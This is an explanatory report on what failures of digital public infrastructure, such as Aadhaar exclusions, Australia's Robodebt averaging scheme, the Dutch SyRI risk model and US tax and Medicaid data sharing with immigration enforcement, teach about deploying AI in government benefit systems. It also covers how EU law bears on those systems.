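# Lessons from digital public infrastructure failures for deploying AI in government services

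## Digital public infrastructure and how it comes to decide benefits

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that many services run on. A ministry that pays a pension over DPI checks the pensioner's identity against a national system, fetches her records from other agencies through a common exchange, and sends the money over a network that banks already use, so it doesn't build its own register of people or payment network. In some countries the poorest people must now go through such systems to get their food rations, pensions and wages, and governments have begun to add artificial intelligence to them.

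Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025), in *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report*, divide DPI into three layers: identity, payments and data exchange. India's Aadhaar identifies people by a 12-digit number tied to their biometrics, Brazil's Pix connects banks and other providers for instant payments, and Estonia's X-Road carries records securely between institutions. Across 210 countries, the researchers found DPI-like identity systems in at least 64, payment systems in 97 and data exchanges in 103. They counted features that public sources confirm, and say it is unclear whether those features are associated with good performance.

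Institutions disagree about what counts as digital public infrastructure (DPI). *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure* (Payne and Canales, 2026) compares five official definitions. The OECD's definition has six components, including digital post and notifications. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open-source software for development, also counts health and education information systems. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that some people now stretch the term to include the internet and GPS.

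Part of the disagreement over definitions affects which failures are counted. The G20's 2023 definition includes respect for human rights, and the World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* says that systems must embed inclusion and privacy by design to work as DPI. Read strictly, these requirements would exclude any system that shuts people out, and its failures would be left out of the record. A definition based on function, such as the three layers, keeps those failures in the record.

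### What governments gain from it

The case for DPI starts with the problems of the separate systems it replaces. Chatham House points to pandemic relief in the United States, where unconnected state systems, some nearly 50 years old, delayed aid and allowed fraud. Oregon commissioned a healthcare portal that never worked properly and that only its supplier understood. A shared identity system means each new service doesn't have to build its own.

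That reuse is extensive in India, where Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, found 183 central government schemes and 301 state-level uses that relied on Aadhaar. In a national survey they cite, 49 percent of respondents had used Aadhaar to get a service for the first time, and for 8 percent it was their first identity document. In their summary of a workshop on India's direct benefit transfers, Kale, Krishnapriya and colleagues credit the infrastructure with changing the scale, speed and monitoring of payments in more than 320 schemes.

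The best-supported gain is lower leakage, the share of government benefits that never reaches the intended recipients. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude from a decade of research that biometric checks reduced leakage in several settings. They cite Barnwal's finding that black-market diversion of subsidised cooking gas, mostly through fake accounts, fell by 15 to 19 percent after the government began paying the subsidy directly to verified people. They add that the effects on recipients depended on the details of implementation.

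### The path of a claim

The example programme, an invented benefit, has 1,000,000 households on its rolls, of which 970,000 are entitled to the money and 30,000 are not. A widow in one of the entitled households comes to a local office to renew her claim. She must pass four checks before she gets the money.

The office first has to authenticate the claimant, which means checking that she is who she says she is, for example by fingerprint, face or one-time code. If her fingerprints have worn smooth or the network is down, the check fails and her claim stops unless the office has a fallback, such as a manual override, that gets her the benefit at once. Muralidharan and colleagues studied food rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where people had to make repeated trips after online authentication came in. How often a claimant faces this check is a design choice. The same economists argue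 that an agency may need to verify each person only once or every few years to remove recipients who do not exist. If people are to collect benefits anywhere in the country, it has to verify every transaction.

Software then compares the widow's entry with other registers, perhaps those for deaths, public payrolls and other benefits, to decide which entries refer to the same person. This is called record linkage. Matching against the payroll can find government employees drawing a benefit meant for the poor, but the software can also confuse the widow with a namesake who has a government job or has died.

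A model may give a benefit claim a risk score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. The agency uses the score to choose which claims to check. A high score can delay payment even if the agency doesn't refuse the claim. If the agency holds the money until an investigator reaches the file, and the queue is four months long, the claimant goes four months without that income and may never receive it.

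A payment can still fail after a benefit is approved. The Wire's *A Tale of Trade-Offs* examines failed payments to farmers in East Godavari, a district of Andhra Pradesh, under PM-KISAN, India's cash transfer to farmers. Researchers used the scheme's public dashboard to collect the records of 39,655 registered farmers who had received none of the instalments due to them by December 2020. Aadhaar-related errors, such as a missing link between the identity number and the payment network, were the cause for about 51 percent of them, and bank-related errors for 5.32 percent. For another 19 percent, the dashboard showed only that a correction was pending with the state. Because the records cover only farmers whose payments failed, they cannot be used to estimate how often payments fail.

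People entitled to benefits also miss out on them before and after these checks. ThePrint describes a framework from the Indian research group Dvara that starts with scheme design, where the eligibility rule may miss poor people, and ends with cash withdrawal, where people may struggle to get money out of their accounts.

Small failure rates add up across successive checks. Suppose each of the four checks wrongly stops 1 percent of the entitled households that reach it. If the failures are independent, about 38,200 of the 970,000 entitled households fail at least one check, more than the number of households wrongly on the rolls. If the same misspelt records cause every failure, the number falls towards 9,700, but each time those households get past one check, they are stopped again at the next.

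### Two kinds of error

An exclusion error is refusing, stopping or failing to deliver a benefit to someone entitled to it. An inclusion error is paying a benefit to someone who is not entitled to it or does not exist. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other because most checks rely on imperfect evidence, and the agency has to choose how much suspicion is enough to stop a payment. The invented figures below show one check on the example programme at three settings.

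| Setting | Non-entitled households stopped | Non-entitled households still paid | Entitled households stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 15,000 | 15,000 | 4,850 |
| Middle | 24,000 | 6,000 | 19,400 |
| Strict | 28,500 | 1,500 | 58,200 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 4,500 more wrong payments, but also 38,800 more correct ones. This is mostly because entitled households on the rolls outnumber those that aren't entitled by about 32 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms stops many correct payments.

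The trade-off between inclusion and exclusion errors does not always hold, because better data can reduce both. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes another exception, which arises when a programme's budget is too small to cover all the poor. Each payment to a household that is not poor then uses money that could have gone to a poor one, so reducing inclusion errors can also reduce exclusion errors, but only if the agency spends the savings on people it had left out.

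Stricter authentication can also exclude more eligible people without reducing a programme's main losses, if those losses don't come from identity fraud. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a fingerprint proves identity but not need. If an earlier survey wrongly classed a comfortable household as poor, that household will pass every identity check. A fingerprint also does not prevent a ration dealer from handing over less grain than he records.

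### Fixed rules, learned models and generative AI

Much of the software in this chain is fixed-rule automation, not AI. It applies conditions that people wrote down, such as refusing a benefit when income exceeds the ceiling. The same facts always give the same result, and an official can identify the rule that produced it. The rule can still be wrong, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts by averaging each person's annual income.

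A learned model derives its conditions from past claims, each with a label such as "correct" or "fraudulent". Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit those labels, and the model then scores new claims. Because the labels come from past investigations, the scores partly reflect whom investigators used to suspect. Generative AI, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, produces text, speech or images. In a benefits office, it might translate a form or summarise a file for a caseworker.

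Any of these can produce an automated decision or only advise. An automated decision is one that software makes, by fixed rules or a learned model, with no person judging the case. The legal and practical risks depend at least as much on whether the software decides or advises as on the technique.

Governments already run AI on top of DPI. *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, by Larson, Pande and Chatterjee, reports that India's Bhashini programme supplies translation and voice support and connects to Aadhaar, the UPI payment system and the country's store of digital documents. *Bridging AI and DPI for Long-term Development* (Ilavarasan, 2025) reports that Indian farmers can ask by voice, in local languages, about crop insurance and government schemes. It also lists fraud detection in digital finance and biometric verification in national ID systems, and describes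 this behind-the-scenes work as the common use of AI at present. So a claimant using DPI is more likely to encounter AI in a check she must pass than in a service that helps her apply. Larson and colleagues, who all work at the consultancy BCG and are enthusiastic about combining AI with DPI, concede that too many projects remain pilots.

### How far the record of DPI carries over to AI

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) and automated decision-making often arrive together, as Payne and Canales observe. Both also operate at a large scale. A mistake in a national system recurs wherever the system runs, so it can harm far more people than one clerk's mistake. Deshmukh and Diepeveen (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure*, write that hundreds of thousands of people have faced suspension of services that depend on DPI, because of technical glitches or because they had not registered their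 biometrics. The risk of harm at this scale is the argument for staged deployment, in which an agency introduces a system to one group at a time and decides after each stage whether to continue. It is also the argument for a stopping rule, a threshold fixed in advance at which the agency halts the rollout or the system.

AI systems would also read the same registers. DPI consists of connected blocks, and Payne and Canales warn that harm in one, such as identity, can spread to payments or data sharing. Even a well-trained model that takes a wrong date of death from the civil register will score the claim as though the widow had died. Connected data also makes function creep more likely, meaning the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose. India's Supreme Court limited mandatory use of Aadhaar in 2018, but Muralidharan and colleagues report that some public and private bodies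 kept demanding it in defiance of the judgment.

The people who most need a benefit are hurt most by going without it while someone corrects an error, and they are often the least equipped for digital checks. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) reports that 2.9 billion people have no digital ID for online transactions, most of them in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Business Today's *World Bank warns against mandatory digital wallets* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the bank cautioned governments against making smartphone wallets compulsory for essential services. The same objection would apply to a compulsory chatbot.

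Payne and Canales note that a small group of technology companies supplies much of digital public infrastructure, often from countries with few safeguards, and that even well-governed states struggle to make foreign suppliers adapt to domestic requirements. Deshmukh and Diepeveen describe one public payment system in which multinational firms hold about 85 percent of the market for the apps people use. A government that buys an AI model from abroad may be unable to inspect it or keep using the version it tested.

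The comparison is weaker when it comes to the model's own behaviour. Unlike a fixed rule, which applies the same test until someone rewrites it, a learned model can become less accurate without being changed, because new claims no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Engineers call this drift, and a successful test before launch does not prevent it. *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework are charting...* (Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan, 2026) describes AI requirements, now part of a standard for open-source public software, that would have little meaning for a payment switch: tests across diverse populations, clear explanations of how the system reaches decisions, and a process for updating the model when problems appear.

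Models are also harder to explain than infrastructure, though recipients may not understand why a payment failed even when no learned model is involved. The Wire describes a 2021 survey of people in three Indian states who had trouble with direct transfers. Of the 1,248 respondents whose payments had failed somewhere in the back end, 51 percent could not say why. An agency's engineers can usually trace such a failure to a specific fault, such as a missing bank link, but a high risk score may come from hundreds of small weights, with no single cause the agency could put in a letter.

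The last difference favours AI, which could help people who never managed to apply, while an identity check at the counter does little for them. Kenya's eCitizen platform is mainly in English and entirely in text. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, argue that language technology could open it to people who read little or cannot see the screen. They add that AI alone will not overcome unemployment and unequal schooling, which also keep people off the platform. An agency could also choose to use record linkage to find entitled households that have never claimed.

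Evidence from digital public infrastructure is most useful for understanding the parts that an AI system reuses, such as identity checks, registers and payment channels. It is less useful on model drift or how staff respond to a model's score. Those questions need evidence from AI systems or, if there is none, from simpler automation.

### The UN safeguards framework

The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework is the main international attempt to turn this experience into guidance. The UN technology envoy's office and the UN Development Programme started work on it in 2023 and released version 1.0 in September 2024. According to the Universal DPI Safeguards Hub, it covers 13 risks, among them exclusion, discrimination and weak institutions, and sets out 18 principles and about 300 recommended processes and practices to address them. It assigns these to governments, regulators, technology providers,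 donors and advocates across five stages, from conception to operations and maintenance.

The document is a catalogue of advice. For the conception stage, it advises baseline studies of feasibility and risk, then a comparison of DPI with alternative policies. Another entry suggests strategic litigation where DPI fails marginalised communities, which is unusual advice in a document meant for governments to adopt.

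Taneja and colleagues report that a 2025 update drew on contributions about AI, children's rights and cybersecurity. The next step will run from November 2026 to September 2027 and is meant to produce Framework 3.0 and a practical guide, according to CADE's *Applications open for 2026–2027 DPI Safeguards Working Groups*.

The framework is voluntary, and governments can adapt it. Its listed practices, by its own description, "may not always indicate the best of practices". Commenting on the interim report with the Aapti Institute, Data Privacy Brasil (2024) praised the range of risks it covered but found no definition of DPI and no parameters for meaningful participation by those affected. Version 1.0 added a definition. Payne and Canales consider principles in general hard to apply without guidance for the particular setting. They wrote their own assessment method partly to carry out the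 framework's call for human rights assessments throughout a system's life.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a government that signs up has changed anything. Fetter and colleagues found that existing measures can show whether a country has a data protection law or an oversight body, but not whether anyone enforces the law. Even the entry on policy alternatives, which calls for studies and comparisons, gives no figure for how much exclusion is too much. In the example programme, the agency would have to decide for itself whether stopping 4,850 entitled households is tolerable, or whether stopping 19,400 is.

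## Settling what the system may lawfully decide and which data it may use

Before an agency measures error rates or buys a model, it needs to know whether the law lets software make the decision and whether it lets the agency use the data in question to make it. An agency may have clear power to let software stop a pension but no power to consult tax records when doing so. It may also hold the records but have no lawful way to base a decision on them, as was the case for Australia's welfare department under Robodebt.

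### Facts and judgment

Some conditions for a benefit depend on facts that can be checked in a register, such as whether a claimant has reached pension age. Software can apply such a rule as well as a clerk, and more consistently, as long as the register is right. Other conditions require judgment, such as whether two people live as a couple or whether a man had a good reason for missing an appointment, because they depend on circumstances that no database holds in full. When a legislature gives officials discretion, it expects them to use it, and software that treats every case alike removes that discretion. In Australia, software unlawfully cancelled some jobseekers' payments in this way, and the country now has a proposed law on automated decisions.

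Germany's general law on administrative procedure makes the same distinction. A public body may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. The separate code for social benefits is looser and allows full automation unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can make an exception, but must include safeguards. Agencies often claim that Article 22 doesn't apply because their software only advises. That claim became weaker in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.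 A benefits agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow the risk score would probably face the same argument.

Automation can also leave a claimant unsure whether an agency has made a decision. In 2018 the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter in which the tax office appeared to waive interest on a man's debt. A majority of the judges held that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had reached a conclusion, so the man could not hold the tax office to it. An agency can avoid this problem if its governing law states that the software's output counts as the decision of a named official.

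For the example programme, an agency might sort its decisions like this:

| Decision | Evidence that settles it | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is old enough | Date of birth in the civil register | Software, if the law allows it and the claimant can correct the register |
| Household income was below the ceiling in the month claimed | Pay received in that month | Software, but only with monthly records |
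| Two adults live as a couple | Shared bills, children, their own account | An official |
| Hardship justifies writing off an overpayment | Health, other debts, the cause of the error | An official |

Income is the awkward row. It looks like a fixed fact, but software can't establish it from figures that cover the wrong period.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients had to report. The Department of Human Services also had income figures from the tax office, usually for a whole year. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income. It then compared this estimate with what the person had reported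 and treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She correctly reports zero income for each fortnight on benefit. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she wrongly appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit.

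Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the first A$150 of income doesn't count, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 60 cents. (These figures are invented.) An assumed income of A$1,000 would reduce her entitlement by 0.60 × A$850, or A$510 a fortnight. For 13 fortnights, the department would bill her A$6,630, although she owes nothing.

More generally, if someone earns *w* a fortnight for *k* fortnights and nothing otherwise, averaging over the year credits them with *kw*/26 of income they did not earn in each fortnight on benefit. At A$2,000 a fortnight, that is about A$462 for six fortnights of work and A$1,538 for 20. The fortnightly error was therefore larger for people who had worked more of the year.

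Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay is the same all year, and many people claim unemployment benefits because their pay has stopped. It can also underestimate income. If the woman had hidden wages she earned while drawing benefit, averaging would have revealed only half of them.

The scheme was unlawful because it relied on averaged annual income, not because a computer did the calculation. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. But the law set the benefit by actual fortnightly income, and an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded this point in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student-benefit recipient. The Federal Court declared that averaging could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the debt.

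Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, staff could ask employers for pay records when a discrepancy appeared. Under the new scheme, as Beach describes it, recipients had to supply information that explained the discrepancy, and if they didn't, the department decided that they owed the money. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Australian financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. Some people would have needed payslips more than five years old. The government collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

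Robodebt is evidence from simpler automation, since its core calculation only averaged a claimant's income across fortnights. A learned model that estimated fortnightly income from a claimant's job and postcode would have the same legal problem. It might be more accurate than averaging, but it would still produce an estimate where the law requires actual income.

### The advice and rulings that officials ignored

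The department responsible for the law objected before Robodebt began. In late 2014, according to the royal commission's account quoted by Beach, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the statute required actual fortnightly income and that averaging income might not comply. Separate policy advice was that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing stating that the plan would need a change in legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed it and agreed that officials should develop the proposal.

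By 3 March the version drafted for Cabinet no longer contained the warning. It did not mention averaging, said that no legislation was necessary, and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal position had reversed within weeks. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

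Appeals brought further warnings. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department accepted the results for those appellants without appealing the legal point, and kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, which the department never had finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, also found against it.

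The royal commission thought that officials should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. In the preface that APRA reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes also criticised the outside checks, saying that the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the tribunal and the office that oversees government legal work had not hindered the scheme at all. The tribunal's members had reached the right answer, but a ruling for one person did not oblige the department to stop using the method on others.

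Holmes recommended that new policy proposals say whether they need legislation and include the underlying legal advice. An agency could adopt that practice for any automated decision, and attach the advice to the version that ministers approve. It also needs a rule that when a tribunal rejects the method itself, and not just the decision in one case, the agency will either appeal promptly or stop using the method altogether. If the department had followed such a rule in 2017, it would have spared people more than two years of unlawful debts.

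### How many debts, and what the settlements cost

Published figures for Robodebt differ because they count different things. According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, so about 52,000 paid nothing. The often-cited figure of 470,000 comes from the government's 2020 refund announcement. It is a count of debts, and one person could have several.

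The reported cost of Robodebt also depends on what is counted. The A$1.2 billion in The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) included refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was new compensation. In June 2026 The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the A$1.763 billion in asserted debts, the A$112 million and a second settlement of A$548.5 million. But the government never collected much of the A$1.763 billion. The cost is about A$1.41 billion if only the money it took and had to return is added to the two settlements.

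| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A$1.763 billion, about 433,000 people | Debts unlawfully asserted |
| A$751 million, about 381,000 people | Money recovered from recipients |
| 470,000 | Debts covered by the 2020 refund announcement |
| A$112 million | Compensation under the 2021 settlement |
| A$548.5 million | Maximum cost of the 2026 settlement |

The second settlement came about because the royal commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the case in 2024. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The parties settled before a trial, so no court has decided that claim. Beach thought the case against the officials was stronger from 2017 onwards, because the scheme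 continued even though its problems were apparent.

He approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can choose A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but may result in a much larger payment. Compensation for psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000. For the first time, people who became ill after the death of someone close to them can claim if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

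People who received a letter and then supplied their own income details get nothing, even if they spent weeks searching for payslips, because the department did not use averaging to calculate their debts. Five of them objected, but Beach considered the exclusion fair.

Claimants also had to register, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that those who missed the deadline would lose their entitlement. Beach counted about 116,000 registrations, while the Australian broadcaster SBS reported about 125,000, a difference that late registrations may explain. Both numbers are less than a third of the 433,000 people against whom the government had asserted debts. One objector pointed out that the 2021 settlement had not required registration, and that poor and vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that this one did.

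Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 as the payment window for the fixed sums. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes legal exemptions that the government also had to arrange. Without them, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced recipients' benefits.

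### Data that people gave for another purpose

Robodebt's main fault was its calculation, but in other cases the source of the data mattered more. Function creep is hard to notice from inside an agency because each new use tends to look reasonable. The data already exist, they could help with a problem the agency has, and reusing them spares claimants another form. But the people in the database gave their details for a different reason, and often had no choice.

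India's Supreme Court tried to set the limits of Aadhaar in September 2018. By four votes to one, the judges upheld the Aadhaar Act and let the government require an Aadhaar number for benefits paid from central funds and for income tax. They struck down the provision that let private companies demand the number under contract, and ended compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones. They also held that no child could lose a benefit for lacking a number. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that denies the upper house a binding vote.

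The permitted uses soon grew again. A 2019 amendment let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar to verify customers who volunteered it. Rules issued in 2020 let the government approve further voluntary uses for what it called good governance, and a January 2025 amendment made private bodies eligible for such approval, for purposes as broad as making residents' lives easier. People can refuse under these rules, but few will if a service takes five minutes with Aadhaar and a week without it. Because the court had restricted compulsion and the government extended the system through consent, the judgment limited Aadhaar less than it first seemed to.

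Documents released under India's right-to-information law indicate that the government of Telangana, a state in southern India, used photographs from the electoral roll in face-recognition software to verify pensioners. Voters had supplied those photographs so that polling staff could recognise them. The state also builds profiles from linked records to judge eligibility for benefits. A pensioner may well prefer taking a selfie to visiting a government office, but someone who objects to face recognition shouldn't have to give up her vote to avoid it.

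Kenya's government registered nearly 40 million people for Huduma Namba, a single identity number backed by biometrics, and began issuing cards in late 2020. In October 2021 the High Court held the rollout invalid because the government had not first carried out a data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment sets out in writing what a system will do with personal data, what harm could follow and how the operator will prevent it. The government argued that the law requiring one came into force after it had collected the data, but the judge applied the law anyway and ordered an assessment.

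An assessment takes little effort before data collection begins, and officials can still drop a field or choose a different design. After 40 million registrations, they are more likely to write it to defend what they have built. The Kenyan ruling concerns only infrastructure, but timing matters at least as much for a learned model, since removing a data source after training usually means retraining the model.

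The Dutch case comes closest to an AI system for benefits. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and applied a risk model to identify people to investigate for fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

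The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate and important aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI pursued it. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not tell whether the model was biased against poor or immigrant areas. Nor did the state automatically tell people when SyRI flagged them. The state did not appeal the ruling.

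The argument for secrecy is partly right. If a model flags everyone who changes bank account twice in a year, publishing that rule would help a careful fraudster avoid it. That justifies withholding particular thresholds, but SyRI's operators withheld nearly everything. An agency could publish the data sources, the type of model and its error rates for different groups, and let an independent auditor see the rest.

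### Tax and health records in US immigration enforcement

In two American cases, a policy change quickly gave existing records a new use. Both concerned data exchange rather than AI, although automation was central to one.

US law has restricted the sharing of tax records since the abuses of the Nixon years. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give information to agencies investigating crimes, if the request meets strict conditions. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sought the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS began processing the requests in July 2025 and had handed over 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped it.

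The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer it asked about, which helps to confirm that the two agencies mean the same person. But the IRS's software accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, whether or not it was a real postal code. Any agency that turns a legal condition into a validation rule could make the same mistake of checking the format of an entry instead of whether it meets the condition.

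Two D.C. Circuit rulings on this arrangement show that data sharing can be lawful in principle but unlawful as the agency has automated it. In February 2026 a panel, in an opinion by Judge Edwards (2026), ruled against immigrant groups that challenged the agreement between the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the court read the statute as allowing the IRS to disclose addresses when it receives a complete request. On 8 September a different panel upheld the block on the IRS's actual practice because the requests were incomplete. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

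The lower court's ruling, *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), had also faulted the IRS for abandoning its policy of strict confidentiality without explaining why or considering the people who had relied on it. Thomson Reuters reports that in a separate case in Massachusetts, a judge found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating data for criminal investigations from civil deportation work. The government has appealed that ruling. Limiting the purposes for which data may be used does little if the receiving agency can't keep to those limits. According to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which supported the challengers, the prohibition remained in place after the September decision while the case continued.

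The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* traces the other dispute, which is about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. A group of states, which has since grown to 22, sued, saying that federal health officials had secretly transferred enrollees' data to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, in June 2025. An agreement in July gave ICE access to databases with records on more than 78 million people.

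In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of Medicaid data with ICE because the agencies had dropped a longstanding policy without a reasoned decision. According to the order, *CA v. HHS Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025), they had not weighed the disruption to Medicaid or considered a narrower arrangement, such as giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally. Chhabria did not think such sharing was always unlawful, and noted that several statutes seemed to permit it.

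The agencies then went through a decision process, and in December Chhabria let them share basic biographical, location and contact details. He continued to block everything else because the agencies could not say what more they needed or why. The Washington Times (2025) reported that health records remained blocked.

These limits did not hold. In March 2026 the states complained that ICE had received a huge dataset that might include people protected by the order. In July, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported that health officials had improperly shared data about millions of people and that ICE had then passed it to Palantir, a data analytics company. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not see the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's). He told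 the parties to agree on how the order applies to others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Law360) notes that he was also unsure about people brought to the country as children who have temporary protection from deportation.

Not every challenge has succeeded. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm to the recipients.

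### The case for sharing, and how to limit it

Governments have serious reasons to reuse data. In a statement reproduced by MyAttorneyUSA (2026), the US health department said it shared Medicaid records so that benefits go only to people lawfully entitled to them. In the tax case, the government argued that the block hindered law enforcement. India wanted to reduce leakage, and the Netherlands wanted to find fraud that no single agency could detect from its own files. Sharing can also spare claimants from having to prove to one office what another already has on record.

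Courts, including the Dutch judges and Chhabria, have mostly accepted these aims. The governments lost where they could not show what they were doing, had taken more data than they could justify, or had skipped a step that the law required. An agency that deals with these points first is in a much better position. In the December 2025 Medicaid ruling, the judge allowed the basic details once the agencies had explained why they needed them.

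Winning in court does not remove the practical harm. In the Medicaid case, state officials and health providers described immigrants leaving the programme and avoiding care because they feared that their details would reach ICE. This evidence comes from the states' side of the lawsuit and doesn't measure how many people left. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is hard to detect because entitled people who are too afraid to claim don't appear in counts of wrongly rejected claims. The New York ruling also suggests that such harm can be hard to prove in time.

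For each data source, an agency should write down why people originally gave the information, which law lets the holder release it, which law lets the agency use it for this decision, and what the holder promised at the time. It should also request as little data as possible. If the eligibility rule is an income ceiling, the tax office can answer yes or no for the relevant month without sending the whole record. The benefits agency then has less data to leak or to hand over when another department asks. The contract or agreement should also forbid passing data on, including to suppliers, and give the original holder a way to check compliance. In the Medicaid case, the states learned through litigation what had happened to their data.

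### What EU law will require of benefit systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for particular uses of AI. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A tool that does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, can be exempt from this category, but not if it profiles people. A risk score based on claimants' personal circumstances would therefore normally count as high-risk.

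The Act divides duties between the supplier of a system (the "provider") and the agency that uses it (the "deployer"). The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, and keep technical documentation. It must also design the system to be appropriately accurate and secure, to record events, and to allow human oversight. An agency that builds its own model takes on these duties.

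The agency must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator. The agency must also tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Before first use, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights: who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. This assessment resembles the one Kenya's government skipped, but it covers rights beyond data protection.

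Complying with the Act does not make a decision lawful. Its recitals state that classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate whether other laws permit its use, so an agency still needs authority under benefits law and data protection law. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, and would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging. An agency that applied the Act's duties only to its AI systems could therefore miss automation like Robodebt's.

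The duties for high-risk benefit systems are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' law firm summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending text, moved the date to 2 December 2027 on the grounds that technical standards and the national bodies that are to assess systems were late. The Act's outright bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the GDPR applies throughout.

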